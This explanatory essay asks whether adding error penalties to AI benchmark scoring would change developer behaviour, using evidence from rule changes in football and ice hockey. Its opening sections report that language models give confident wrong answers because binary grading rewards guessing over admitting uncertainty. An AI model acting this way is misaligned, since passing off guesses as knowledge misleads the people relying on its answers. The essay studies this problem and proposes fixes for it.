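# Can rewriting the scoring rules of a dominant benchmark change how AI developers optimise?

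## What a scoring rule rewards and how AI benchmarks are scored

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of marking the responses. Its scoring rule is the formula that turns responses into points, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores. Developers, buyers and the press treat a handful of benchmarks as main measures of how good a model is, and most of these dominant benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed deducting points for wrong answers on the existing benchmarks, to encourage developers to build models that admit uncertainty. Argument alone cannot settle whether developers would do so, but sports leagues and examination boards have changed their scoring rules many times, and researchers have studied how competitors responded.

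### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author. The prompt asked the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a confident error, a wrong answer given as if it were right, which in language models is usually called a hallucination. The model could instead have abstained, for example by replying "I don't know".

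Binary grading gives one point for a correct response and none for anything else, including an abstention. If a question asks for a person's birthday, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about ten points and will rank above a model that always abstains. It will also have given about 3,640 false birthdays without losing any points for them.

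Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining, which scores zero under binary grading, is never the best response. Whatever a model believes about the correct answer, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. The case is slightly weaker for free-form questions, where, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some signal better than noise.

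The usual headline figure on a benchmark is accuracy, the number of correct answers as a share of all questions. Accuracy alone does not reveal the error rate, which is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, because a low accuracy can come from many errors or from many abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions:

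| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three and a half times as many wrong answers.

Binary grading is the norm. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that featured on influential leaderboards in 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty both count as failures. The exception was WildBench, which marks replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so guessing may score better than abstaining on WildBench too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* looked at four dominant benchmarks in 2026 and found none that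 rewards an abstention.

### The break-even probability

An error penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays when p − L(1 − p) is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

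p > L / (1 + L).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. The last column below shows what answering is worth to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Break-even probability | Expected score at p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A benchmark designer can calculate the penalty L from a desired confidence level t, using L = t / (1 − t). (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, but the formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before they answer, uses L = 4, so its break-even probability is 80%. Other formulas can set the same break-even probability on a different scale. One gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*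 (2026), with a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and an abstention earns zero.

Even a small penalty can reorder a leaderboard. On the SimpleQA figures above, any L greater than about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. With L = 1, the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which gives GPT-5-mini −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both. These calculations assume the models' answers stay the same, though a penalty is meant to change them.

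A model can follow the formula's incentive well only if it has a fairly accurate estimate of its own chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the rule does not ensure this. Under L = 3, a model that estimates its chance of being right at 90% but is right only 60% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

A football team that is level late in a match faces a similar choice between protecting the draw and attacking. If the league awards three points for a win instead of two, attacking becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of success.

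### How a score reaches a model

A scoring rule can affect a language model's behaviour through the developer's choices, training, or the instructions that come with a question. Evidence about one of these routes is of little use for judging the others.

Developers use benchmark scores throughout their work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, report that a modern release comes with scores on more than 40 benchmarks, and that developers have by then run the same tests many times to track training, compare designs and pick the version to release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the Copilot team scored checkpoints, the saved copies of a model at successive points in training, on a small internal benchmark with a maximum score of 19. Scores rose and fell between neighbouring checkpoints, with a low of 14,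 and both models that the company shipped had the top score in their training runs. With a different scoring formula, the team might have picked a different checkpoint. However, the benchmark was the team's own, and a public leaderboard may influence such decisions less.

Benchmark scores and questions also guide the choice of training data. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected training documents by how closely they matched benchmark examples. An error penalty would not change that selection, because the questions would be the same. A benchmark can therefore influence a developer greatly even if its scoring rule has little effect. The hope that a penalty would change what developers do rests on a narrower point from Kalai and colleagues, that methods that reduce hallucination often lower accuracy too, which discourages developers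 from adopting them.

A scoring rule can also be used directly as the reward in training. Training then strengthens whatever tendencies earn points, so if the rule deducts points for errors, the model should learn to abstain more often when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses its penalised rule both to train a model and to evaluate it. A developer can do the same before any leaderboard changes, but has less reason to while leaderboards count every abstention as a failure.

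Finally, a question can tell the model how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored, which is called an open rubric. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to SimpleQA that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess, GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini reached with the same instruction, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Neither model had been retrained, so the earlier gap in accuracy between them seems to have reflected a difference in willingness to guess rather than in knowledge.

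*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, by contrast, did not tell the products it tested about its scoring rule and applied the penalty only afterwards. Its scores therefore reflect the behaviour that companies had chosen to ship. Neither design shows what a developer would do if a dominant benchmark adopted the penalty. Finding that out requires observing developers before and after a scoring change.

### How to tell that a rule caused a change

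The simplest method compares behaviour before and after a new rule, but other changes over the same period can look like effects of the rule. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, a guide to study design, calls this problem history bias and gives an example from heart attack care. Investigators recruited respected doctors to recommend appropriate drugs to their colleagues. Use of two life-saving drugs rose and routine use of a harmful one fell, but the same changes occurred in hospitals outside the programme. Without those hospitals for comparison, the programme would have appeared to cause changes that were happening anyway.

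This problem is acute for language models. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues note, and this happened while binary grading was the norm. A further fall after a benchmark introduced a penalty would by itself prove very little about the penalty's effect.

Taking many measurements before and after the change shows whether a trend was already under way. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* describes this design, the interrupted time series, as suited to interventions that reach a whole population at a clearly defined time. To rule out the effect of another event at about the same time, a study also needs a control group of comparable matches, teams or models to which the new rule does not apply. *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits* used Scotland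 as the control for the reorganisation of England's health service, because the Act did not apply in Scotland and the two countries had similar populations and health systems.

If goals per match rise by 0.3 in a league with a new rule and by 0.2 in a similar league without it, the estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 0.1 goals. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that goals per match would have changed by the same amount in both leagues without the new rule. That assumption can fail, and there is more than one way to include a control group in the analysis. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compared four of them on simulated data, both where the assumptions held and where they did not.

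Staggered start dates can partly replace a control group. *Intervening at the Setting Level to Prevent Behavioral Incidents* followed five child care agencies that began a programme in 2010 and six that began it in 2011. If incidents fall in both groups, each after its own starting date, an outside event becomes a less likely explanation. Researchers can make a similar check when a rule is later withdrawn, since a coincidental trend would have to reverse at about the same time to produce the same pattern.

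A dominant AI benchmark usually has one scoring rule for everyone, so a change to it applies to every developer on the same day. Benchmarks that keep their old rules might serve as a comparison, but they test the same models, so a model that has learned to abstain for one may also abstain on the others.

### What studies of rule changes in football codes are worth

Sports researchers could have used these methods but mostly have not. *The effects of rule changes in football-code team sports* (Rennie, Chesson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 46 studies: 20 on soccer, 16 on rugby union, six on rugby league and four on Australian rules football. Of these, 85% reported that the rule change had an effect, but only 12 of the 46 adequately adjusted for other factors that might explain the result. Thirty-four studies compared the same population before and after the change, while 12 compared two different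 populations, such as a competition with the new rule and another with the old one. One study calculated its statistical power, which shows whether the data are sufficient to detect an effect. None had preregistered its methods, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers settled on their hypotheses after seeing the results.

The reviewers judged the evidence to be at high risk of bias and noted that journals are more likely to publish positive findings. The 85% figure therefore probably overstates how often rule changes work. Some findings also conflict. After rugby union changed the referee's call at the scrum, studies of northern hemisphere rugby found more frequent resets, while studies of southern hemisphere rugby found fewer.

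Changing the rules can change behaviour. When rugby union raised the value of a conversion and lowered that of penalties and drop goals, teams scored more tries and fewer penalties, which the new points favoured. Rule changes more often fail by changing behaviour without producing the intended benefit than by having no effect. Rennie and colleagues describe trials that lowered the legal tackle height in rugby from the shoulder to the armpit. Tacklers stood less upright and made less contact with the head and neck, but the concussion rate did not fall significantly. Open play decreased after a 2012 rugby rule meant to encourage it, as teams turned to close-range carries.

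A new rule can also change the measurement. Recorded concussions at the Rugby World Cup rose from 7.8 per 1,000 player hours in 2011 to 13.9 in 2015, the year head injury assessments became part of rugby's laws. The reviewers attribute the rise to better detection.

Any change of scoring rule, in a league, an examination or an AI benchmark, thus raises four questions:

- What did the rule reward at the margin? In other words, at what chance of success did taking the risk begin to pay?
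- What did competitors do?
- How well does the study separate the effect of the rule from everything else that changed?
- What happened that nobody had intended?

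## Football: three points for a win

In 1981 the English Football League began to give three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one point and a defeat none. The League's crowds had fallen by almost half since the 1950s, as Lee and Parinduri note in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?* (2013). Haugen and Heen write in *Point Score Systems and Cooperative Incentives* (2018) that the League gave dull play as its main reason for the change.

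Reade and van Ours explain in *Consumer Perceptions Matter* (2024) that supporters of the rule had visiting teams in mind. When a win was worth two points, a visiting team that defended throughout might draw two away matches and collect two points, the same as if it had played more boldly, won one and lost the other. With three points for a win, a win and a loss would bring three points, while two draws would still bring only two.

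FIFA, football's world governing body, used the rule at the 1994 World Cup in the United States because it feared that American audiences would dislike draws. It adopted the rule for league football in 1995, and most leagues that still gave two points for a win switched at about the same time. FIFA hoped that teams would attack more, producing more goals and fewer draws, and that more people would watch. Terry Neill, a former manager of Arsenal, had been less enthusiastic about the English reform, predicting that teams leading by one goal would defend more.

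### What the extra point rewards

Suppose the score is level near the end of a match, with time for at most one more goal. A team can sit back and keep the draw, which is worth one point, or open up the game so that one side or the other will score. If p is the team's chance of scoring that goal, opening up the game earns it 2p points on average under 2-1-0 and 3p points under 3-1-0. This beats the draw when p is above 1/2 under the old rule and above 1/3 under the new one. Three points for a win therefore makes attacking worthwhile even for a team that is more likely to concede next than to score, as long as it is less than twice as likely.

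The reform lowered the error penalty relative to the reward for success, L, from 1 to 0.5. This made risk-taking more attractive, whereas an error penalty on an AI benchmark would make it less attractive.

But the extra point gives a team that is already ahead more reason to defend. Another goal earns it no more points, while an equaliser now means losing two points instead of one. The table shows how many points the next goal is worth if nobody scores again.

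| Score | Gain from scoring, 2-1-0 | Gain from scoring, 3-1-0 | Loss from conceding, 2-1-0 | Loss from conceding, 3-1-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One goal ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One goal behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same rule therefore rewards attack when the score is level and defence when a team leads, as Neill expected. A team one goal behind gains no more from an equaliser than before, but coming back to win is worth an extra point.

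The change also raises the total points awarded in a match with a winner from two to three, while a draw still awards two. If two equal teams open up the game, each has a 50% chance of scoring the next goal. Under 2-1-0, opening up is therefore worth one point to each team on average, the same as a draw. Under 3-1-0, it is worth 1.5 points to each, which is more than either would get from a draw.

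Real matches can have more than one goal, and whether to attack is less clear earlier in the game. In Brocas and Carrillo's (2004) model, as summarised by Lee and Parinduri, the rule gives teams a reason to attack late in a level match but, under some conditions, to defend early on. A team that avoids falling behind can try for a winner near the end, when the opponent has little time to reply. On average, teams in this model defend more under 3-1-0. Haugen (2008) used a different model and reached the opposite conclusion, so theory alone does not settle whether the rule should produce more attacking football.

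### Goals and draws after the change

In England's top division, average goals per game rose from 2.5 in 1970–81 to 2.6 in 1981–92, according to figures that Reade and van Ours take from Bloyce and Murphy (2008). Haugen and Heen calculate that draws made up 27% of top-division matches both from 1946 to 1981 and afterwards. Goals rose more in the fifth tier, where Reade and van Ours report an increase from 2.66 per match in 1979–81, with two points for a win, to 2.93 in 1981–83, with three. However, that league was only two years old when the rule changed, and none of these comparisons has a control group.

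Lee and Parinduri studied 9,560 games played from 1980 to 2010 in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, which changed its rule between the 1994/95 and 1995/96 seasons. They used regression discontinuity, which fits a smooth curve to the results over time and measures how far it jumps at the rule change. A rule that takes effect overnight should cause a jump, while new tactics, better balls and freer movement of players between countries should alter results gradually.

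Goals rose by only 0.02 per game in the first half and 0.12 in the second, and the share of games with a winner rose by one percentage point, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The only clear change was that teams behind at half-time scored about 0.12 more goals in the second half, an increase of 15%. They may have attacked more, or their opponents may have dropped back to protect the lead. The number of goals scored by teams ahead at half-time did not change significantly.

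These results are better evidence against a large immediate effect than against a modest one. The standard errors on the goal estimates are larger than the estimates themselves, and the comparison depends most on the seasons closest to the change, which had 306 games each. Lee and Parinduri also tested more than a dozen outcomes, so the one significant result could have arisen by chance. That result did reappear when they looked only at the second half of each season, when each match matters more to teams competing for the title or trying to avoid relegation.

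According to Lee and Parinduri, Dilger and Geyer (2009) had reached a more favourable conclusion about the same league, finding that the rule reduced draws in the Bundesliga when German Cup matches were used as a control group. Lee and Parinduri doubt that the cup was a suitable control. The shares of matches drawn in the two competitions were already diverging before 1995. Afterwards, league draws did not fall at once, while cup draws became more common for some other reason. In a difference-in-differences estimate, that rise in cup draws would look like a fall in league draws caused by the rule.

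Studies of many countries are more positive on average, but the results vary widely between leagues. Using data on 35 countries over 30 years, Moschini (2010) found more goals and fewer draws under 3-1-0. Lee and Parinduri point out that the effects were smaller in Europe than elsewhere, and that the effect on goals was negative and significant in Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic. Neither goals nor draws changed significantly in about a fifth of the leagues, according to *Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs for soccer league match* (2024), a study of an Irish reform that also reviews earlier research. The review covers Alfano and colleagues (2021), who applied a regression discontinuity to Italy's Serie A and concluded that teams there became keener to win than to draw, whereas the same design gave a different answer in Germany.

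The disagreement is partly because draws and goals can change independently. Aylott and Aylott (2007) compared seven leagues and reported that goals increased within two to three years of the change everywhere except Germany. Statisticians later re-analysed the same data, which covered about six seasons before the rule and seven after it in each country, using a change-point model, a method for estimating whether and when an average shifted. They found no change in average goals in any of the seven leagues. They found strong evidence of fewer draws in Albania, Brazil, England and Poland, weak evidence in Germany, and none in Romania or Scotland. The result for England need not contradict Haugen and Heen's constant 27%, since their comparison goes back to 1946 and draws may have been unusually common just before 1981.

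Shepotylo, in *The Law of Unintended Consequences in Soccer*, explains how the rule could reduce draws without adding goals. In a large sample of European championships from 1990 to 1997, the proportion of draws fell significantly but scoring did not rise. Teams had more to gain from scoring while the match was level, but also more reason to protect a lead. These two effects on goals offset each other, as the table of incentives above would suggest. Teams that had previously relied on draws responded most, attacking more in away matches and becoming considerably less likely to draw.

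The rule's effect also depends on the gap in quality between the two teams. Guedes and Machado (2002), in *Changing rewards in contests*, tested what they call the naive hypothesis, that the new rule would make every team attack more. Their model predicts that when one side is much weaker, a larger reward for winning makes that side defend more, and matches in the Portuguese first division supported the prediction. After the change, favourites in the betting market scored more goals and underdogs, usually the visitors, scored fewer, according to the summary in del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2009), *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*. A team with a 20% chance of scoring the next goal is below the break-even probability under either rule, so the extra point gives it little reason to attack, while its stronger opponent has more to gain from winning. Because these responses are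 opposite, the average effect over all matches can be near zero.

The largest sample is in *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws*, in which Riedl and colleagues analysed 118,148 matches in 24 countries. Draws fell slightly, but the fall was already visible two seasons before each league adopted the rule. The researchers call this an anticipation effect. However, teams did not yet get the extra point for a win in those seasons, and an existing downward trend would look the same.

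Even under 3-1-0, Riedl and colleagues found 18% more draws than their statistical model of goal-scoring predicted. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. If a lost point counts λ times as much as a gained one, a team that is level should attack when 2p > λ(1 − p), which means

p > λ / (2 + λ).

Riedl and colleagues used λ = 2.25, which gives a break-even probability of 53%, down from 69% under the old rule. An evenly matched team would therefore still prefer to keep the draw. But this explanation depends on the value of λ, which is disputed. Two recent meta-analyses cited in *Assessing an experimental rule change* put λ at 1.1 to 1.53 and at 1.82 to 2.10, which gives break-even probabilities of 35% to 51%. At the lower end of that range, an evenly matched team should attack.

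### Extra points for away wins

The League of Ireland tried a more elaborate rule in 1981/82, the season England moved to three points for a win. To make visiting teams attack, it awarded four points for an away win and two for an away draw, compared with three and one at home. The league replaced this rule with ordinary 3-1-0 scoring after one season, went back to 2-1-0 a year later, and adopted 3-1-0 permanently in 1993.

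*Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs for soccer league match* compares the two trial seasons with the two seasons before and the two after, using 1,324 matches. It adjusts for the home team, the pairing of teams and the home team's manager. In 1981/82, home teams scored about 0.2 more goals per match, a statistically significant increase, while visiting teams scored no more than usual. The share of draws was about four percentage points lower in the raw figures, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

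The league had raised the value of an away draw as well as an away win. A visiting team that was level therefore stood to gain two points by scoring and lose two by conceding, so its break-even probability was still 50%, as under 2-1-0. The rule was aimed at visiting teams, but it changed the incentive only for home teams, which when level stood to gain two points by scoring and lose one by conceding.

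England's fifth tier, then called the Alliance Premier League, tried another variant from 1983 to 1986, with three points for an away win but only two for a home win. This did give visitors the stronger incentive to attack:

| Competition | Team | Win | Draw | Loss | Break-even probability when level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Ireland, 1981/82 | Home | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| League of Ireland, 1981/82 | Away | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
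| Alliance Premier League, 1983–86 | Home | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Alliance Premier League, 1983–86 | Away | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The Irish study reaches a similar result by a different method. A team's league position depends on its rivals' points as well as its own, so a team may care about how many more points it takes from a match than its opponent does. In the 1981/82 season, visitors gained one point on their hosts with a draw and four with a win, and lost three with a defeat. If attacking gives the visitors a probability p of winning and they otherwise lose, it beats a certain draw when 4p − 3(1 − p) > 1, so p must exceed 4/7, or 57%. The same calculation for the home team gives 3/7, or 43%, and home teams won 42% of matches over the six seasons.

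This reasoning fits the trial season better than the next one. Under 3-1-0 in 1982/83, home teams received the same points as in the trial for every result, and visitors now had a stronger incentive to attack as well. Yet neither scored significantly more than under 2-1-0. The study's suggested explanation is that the home team's advantage disappeared once both sides faced the same rewards. A simpler possibility is that something else about the 1981/82 season favoured home teams, which one season of data cannot rule out. A comparison with Irish cup matches also found no significant effect, although it included only 21 cup matches from the trial season.

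In the English case, Reade and van Ours examined 3,532 matches from eight seasons and found that the rule did not affect results. Home teams won 46% of matches under it, compared with 49–50% before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule did change the final league tables. With the same results, three points for every win would have made Bath City champions instead of Wealdstone in 1983/84, and Nuneaton Borough instead of Maidstone United a year later.

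The league also lost spectators. Average attendance fell from 919 in 1981–83 to 800 under the uneven rule, and recovered to 921 in the season after the league dropped it. Reade and van Ours suspect that supporters stayed away because they thought the system unfair, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Attendance throughout English football was also at a low point in the mid-1980s.

### Fouls and defending in Spain

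Goals and draws show little about how teams were trying to win. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, examines Spanish teams' attacking play and their sabotage, which in economics means effort spent on lowering a rival's output. In most workplaces people hide sabotage, but football referees record much of it as fouls and cards.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used the same teams in a second competition, where incentives had not changed, as their control group. If Spanish football was becoming rougher or more attacking in general, the change should have appeared in both competitions. Del Corral and colleagues report that the league seasons studied were 1994/95, the last with two points for a win, and 1998/99, by which time teams had had several years to adjust.

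Teams did attack more, with increases in both shots on goal and corners, as Palacios-Huerta reports in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, a survey of what economists have learned from sport. Fouls and yellow cards increased too. Both increases were statistically significant, according to Dawson's (2014) *Book Review* of Palacios-Huerta's *Beautiful Game Theory*. The extra attacking and obstruction offset each other, so the number of goals did not change.

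Within matches, teams did what the incentive encouraged. They attacked more until they scored the first goal and then concentrated on protecting their lead, according to strategy+business' *What the Beautiful Game Reveals about the Dismal Science*. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams in the lead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts to score.

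The rule also worked against its commercial purpose. Teams that committed more sabotage drew smaller crowds when they played away, and Garicano and Palacios-Huerta conclude that the change reduced attendance. Teams attacked more, as FIFA had wanted, but this did not bring the expected increase in goals and spectators.

This is the most informative of the studies of three points for a win, because it measures behaviour as well as results and uses the same teams' matches in a knockout cup as a control. The control still has weaknesses. *Assessing an experimental rule change* argues that teams play more cautiously in the cup, where a single defeat eliminates them. That difference would bias the estimate only if it changed between the two seasons. The comparison would also understate the effect if players became used to tackling harder in the league and did the same in the cup.

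Del Corral and colleagues object to the choice of seasons. In 1998/99 FIFA also made tackling from behind a red-card offence, which could have changed how teams fouled and how referees punished them. The control group should remove much of this problem if the new law applied in both competitions. Del Corral and colleagues still compared 1994/95 with 1995/96, the first season with three points for a win, when most of the players were the same and no other rule had changed. They counted red cards, which hurt a team more than yellow cards because the team cannot replace the dismissed player. The table gives dismissals per match, by the state of the match for the offending team.

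| State of the match | 1994/95 | 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Dismissals almost doubled among teams that were winning and fell among teams that were losing. The rise remained after del Corral and colleagues adjusted for the time played, the size of the lead, local rivalries, the teams and the referee. In 1994/95, a winning team was less likely than a level team to have a player sent off in any given minute, but a season later it was more likely. The chance of a red card in the last ten minutes also rose, whatever the score. A late dismissal harms a team less, because the team has to play with ten men for only a few minutes.

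In an analysis that ignored the state of the match, the chance of a red card did not change significantly in the new season, because the rise among winning teams and the fall among losing teams cancelled out. Someone who checked only the overall risk could have concluded that the rule had no side effects.

There was no control group, so other changes between the two seasons could explain the difference. Stricter refereeing is not an obvious explanation, since it should also have raised dismissals among losing teams. But the numbers are small, with winning teams receiving about 27 dismissals in 380 matches in the first season and about 60 in 462 matches in the second. The study also assumes that red cards are a constant fraction of all foul play, including fouls the referee misses.

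More recent evidence fits the idea that teams foul to protect a narrow lead. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, finds that yellow cards are most frequent when one goal separates the teams, and that fouls decline as the margin grows. The study covers only matches played under the three-point rule, so it cannot show whether the rule changed how often teams foul.

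### The incentive to trade wins

Haugen and Heen argue that three points for a win also gives teams a reason to cooperate. In most leagues each pair of teams meets twice, once at each ground. If both let the home side win, each gets three points from the two matches, while two draws would give each only two. Under 2-1-0, both arrangements give two points each, so there is no such incentive, and the same is true whenever a win is worth exactly twice as much as a draw.

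The gain from collusion is smaller than this comparison suggests, because two honest matches will not always end in draws. Haugen and Heen model two equal teams for which a win, a draw and a defeat are equally likely. Over two honest matches, each team can expect

2 × (3 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2.67 points,

so trading wins adds only a third of a point. A clearly better team would rather play to win. If the chance of a draw is 25%, the better team does best by playing honestly once its chance of winning each match is above about 42%. The incentive to collude is therefore strongest between teams of similar quality, whose matches are usually the most interesting to watch. The teams would not need an explicit agreement either, since each could simply make less effort away from home and expect the other to do the same.

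Haugen and Heen looked for signs of collusion by comparing 25 top European leagues in the season ending in 2017. They reasoned that leagues with evenly matched teams should have more draws if everyone plays honestly, and collusion would hide this pattern. They found no relationship between how balanced a league was and its share of draws, which ranged from 18.9% in Austria to 32.8% in Albania. They call the result suspicious but say it does not prove collusion.

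This is weak circumstantial evidence. Leagues differ in how many goals their teams score, which also affects the number of draws, and a sample of 25 could easily miss a real relationship. All the leagues used 3-1-0, so the comparison cannot show whether the rule made anything worse. *Three-Point-For-Win in Soccer* (Shepotylo, 2010) raises the same danger of teams trading points, particularly in long tournaments where they can deal with each other repeatedly. If teams do trade wins, there would be fewer draws without any more attacking, so a fall in draws is a poor measure of the rule's success.

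Haugen and Heen see a further incentive in the transfer market. They imagine two teams so evenly matched that they always draw, and a transfer that gives the buyer a 1% chance of winning. Under 2-1-0, the buyer's expected score rises to 1.01 points and the seller's falls to 0.99, so their combined total stays at 2. Under 3-1-0, the buyer expects 1.02 points and the seller still expects 0.99, so the total rises to 2.01. Making teams less equal therefore increases their combined points, which favours a league with a few dominant clubs. In England, the top five teams each season have won 44% of their away matches since 1981, up from 37% before. But Haugen and Heen date the decline in competitive balance from the mid-1970s, several years before the new rule, so it must have had other causes too.

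They recommend a return to 2-1-0, or any other rule that makes a win worth twice a draw. Norwegian ice hockey comes close to this without having draws. A win in normal time earns three points, while a match that goes to overtime gives two to the winner and one to the loser, so every match distributes three points. North America's National Hockey League stopped distributing the same number of points in every match in 1999, when it began to award a point for losing in overtime.

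## Ice hockey: a point for losing in overtime

The National Hockey League (NHL) of the United States and Canada introduced five minutes of overtime in the 1983–84 season for matches tied after the normal 60 minutes. The first goal ended the match, and the winner received two points and the loser none. If nobody scored, each team received one point. The league came to feel that teams played overtime too conservatively because they feared losing the point they had already earned, as Shmanske and Lowenthal explain in *Overtime Incentives in the National Hockey League (NHL)* (2007).

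From the 1999–2000 season, a team that reached overtime kept its one point even if it lost, and a team that scored in overtime received a second. The league also cut each side from five skaters to four in overtime, which left more open ice. In 2005–06 the league eliminated draws by adding a shootout. If overtime produces no goal, the teams take turns at penalty shots, and the winner gets two points and the loser one. In 2015 the league reduced overtime to three skaters a side, according to Sports Illustrated's *NHL Overtime Rules Explained*.

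### What the overtime point rewards

Before 1999, a team in overtime had the same incentives as a level football team under 2-1-0, with a break-even probability of 50%. Under the new rule, a team kept its point even if it conceded, so the break-even probability fell to zero, as under binary grading.

The rule had the opposite effect on the 60 minutes before overtime. Teams share two points if a match is settled in normal time and three if it is settled later, so evenly matched teams average 1 point each in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Two teams that are level with a few minutes left both gain by waiting for overtime, and they can do so without any agreement.

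As in the football example, let p be the team's chance of scoring the next goal if it opens up the game. Let q be its chance of winning the second point if it waits and the match goes past 60 minutes. Opening up earns 2p points on average and waiting earns 1 + q, so opening up pays when

p > (1 + q) / 2.

In the first four seasons of the new rule, 47% of overtimes produced a goal, so an average team had a 23% chance of winning the second point. Since the shootout was introduced, one team always wins that point, so an average team's chance, q, is 50%.

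| Seasons | Value of reaching overtime | Break-even probability in normal time | Break-even probability in overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 to 1998–99 | 1 point | 50% | 50% |
| 1999–2000 to 2003–04 | 1.23 points | 62% | 0% |
| From 2005–06 | 1.5 points | 75% | 50% |

The shootout thus strengthened the incentive to wait in normal time and removed the special incentive to attack in overtime. A team that reaches the shootout has an even chance of winning the second point, so a team now loses half a point on average by conceding in overtime.

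A stronger team has less reason to wait for overtime. Jason Abrevaya, an economist then at Purdue University, had used a model in which every team would defend late in a level match. Longley and Sankaran (2007), in *The Incentive Effects of Overtime Rules in Professional Hockey*, replied with a model in which a team's choice depends on how strong it thinks it is relative to its opponent, so some teams keep attacking. The formula above gives the same result for the first years of the rule. If a team has the same chance of scoring the next goal in normal time and in overtime, and 47% of overtimes produce a goal, it does better by attacking once that chance exceeds 65%.

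Since 2005, even a strong team should wait for overtime unless it expects its advantage to shrink after 60 minutes. If it is as likely to win the second point as to score the next goal in normal time, then q equals p, and 2p can never exceed 1 + p. Its advantage probably does shrink. *Overtime, loser points unleashing chaos in NHL's Season of Parity* (Pidutti, 2025) describes overtime and shootout results as mostly random, noting that the Toronto Maple Leafs won 8 of 16 in one season and 10 of 12 in the next. If the second point is a coin toss, a team should attack in normal time when its chance of scoring next is above 75%.

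### More goals in overtime, and more overtime

Banerjee, Swinnen and Weersink (2004), in *Skating on Thin Ice*, collected results for four seasons before the change and four after. The table gives their counts and the shares calculated from them.

| Season | Matches | Reached overtime | Share of matches | Overtimes with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 1,066 | 201 | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| 1996–97 | 1,066 | 214 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
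| 1997–98 | 1,066 | 219 | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| 1998–99 | 1,107 | 222 | 20.1% | 27.0% |
| 1999–2000 | 1,148 | 260 | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| 2000–01 | 1,230 | 261 | 21.2% | 46.7% |
| 2001–02 | 1,230 | 263 | 21.4% | 45.2% |
| 2002–03 | 1,230 | 307 | 25.0% | 50.2% |

Overtime scoring rose sharply as soon as the rule changed. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted for the two teams' payrolls, since richer teams tend to have better attackers, and for whether the teams were in the same conference (one half of the league). After this adjustment, the odds of an overtime goal were about twice as high under the new rule.

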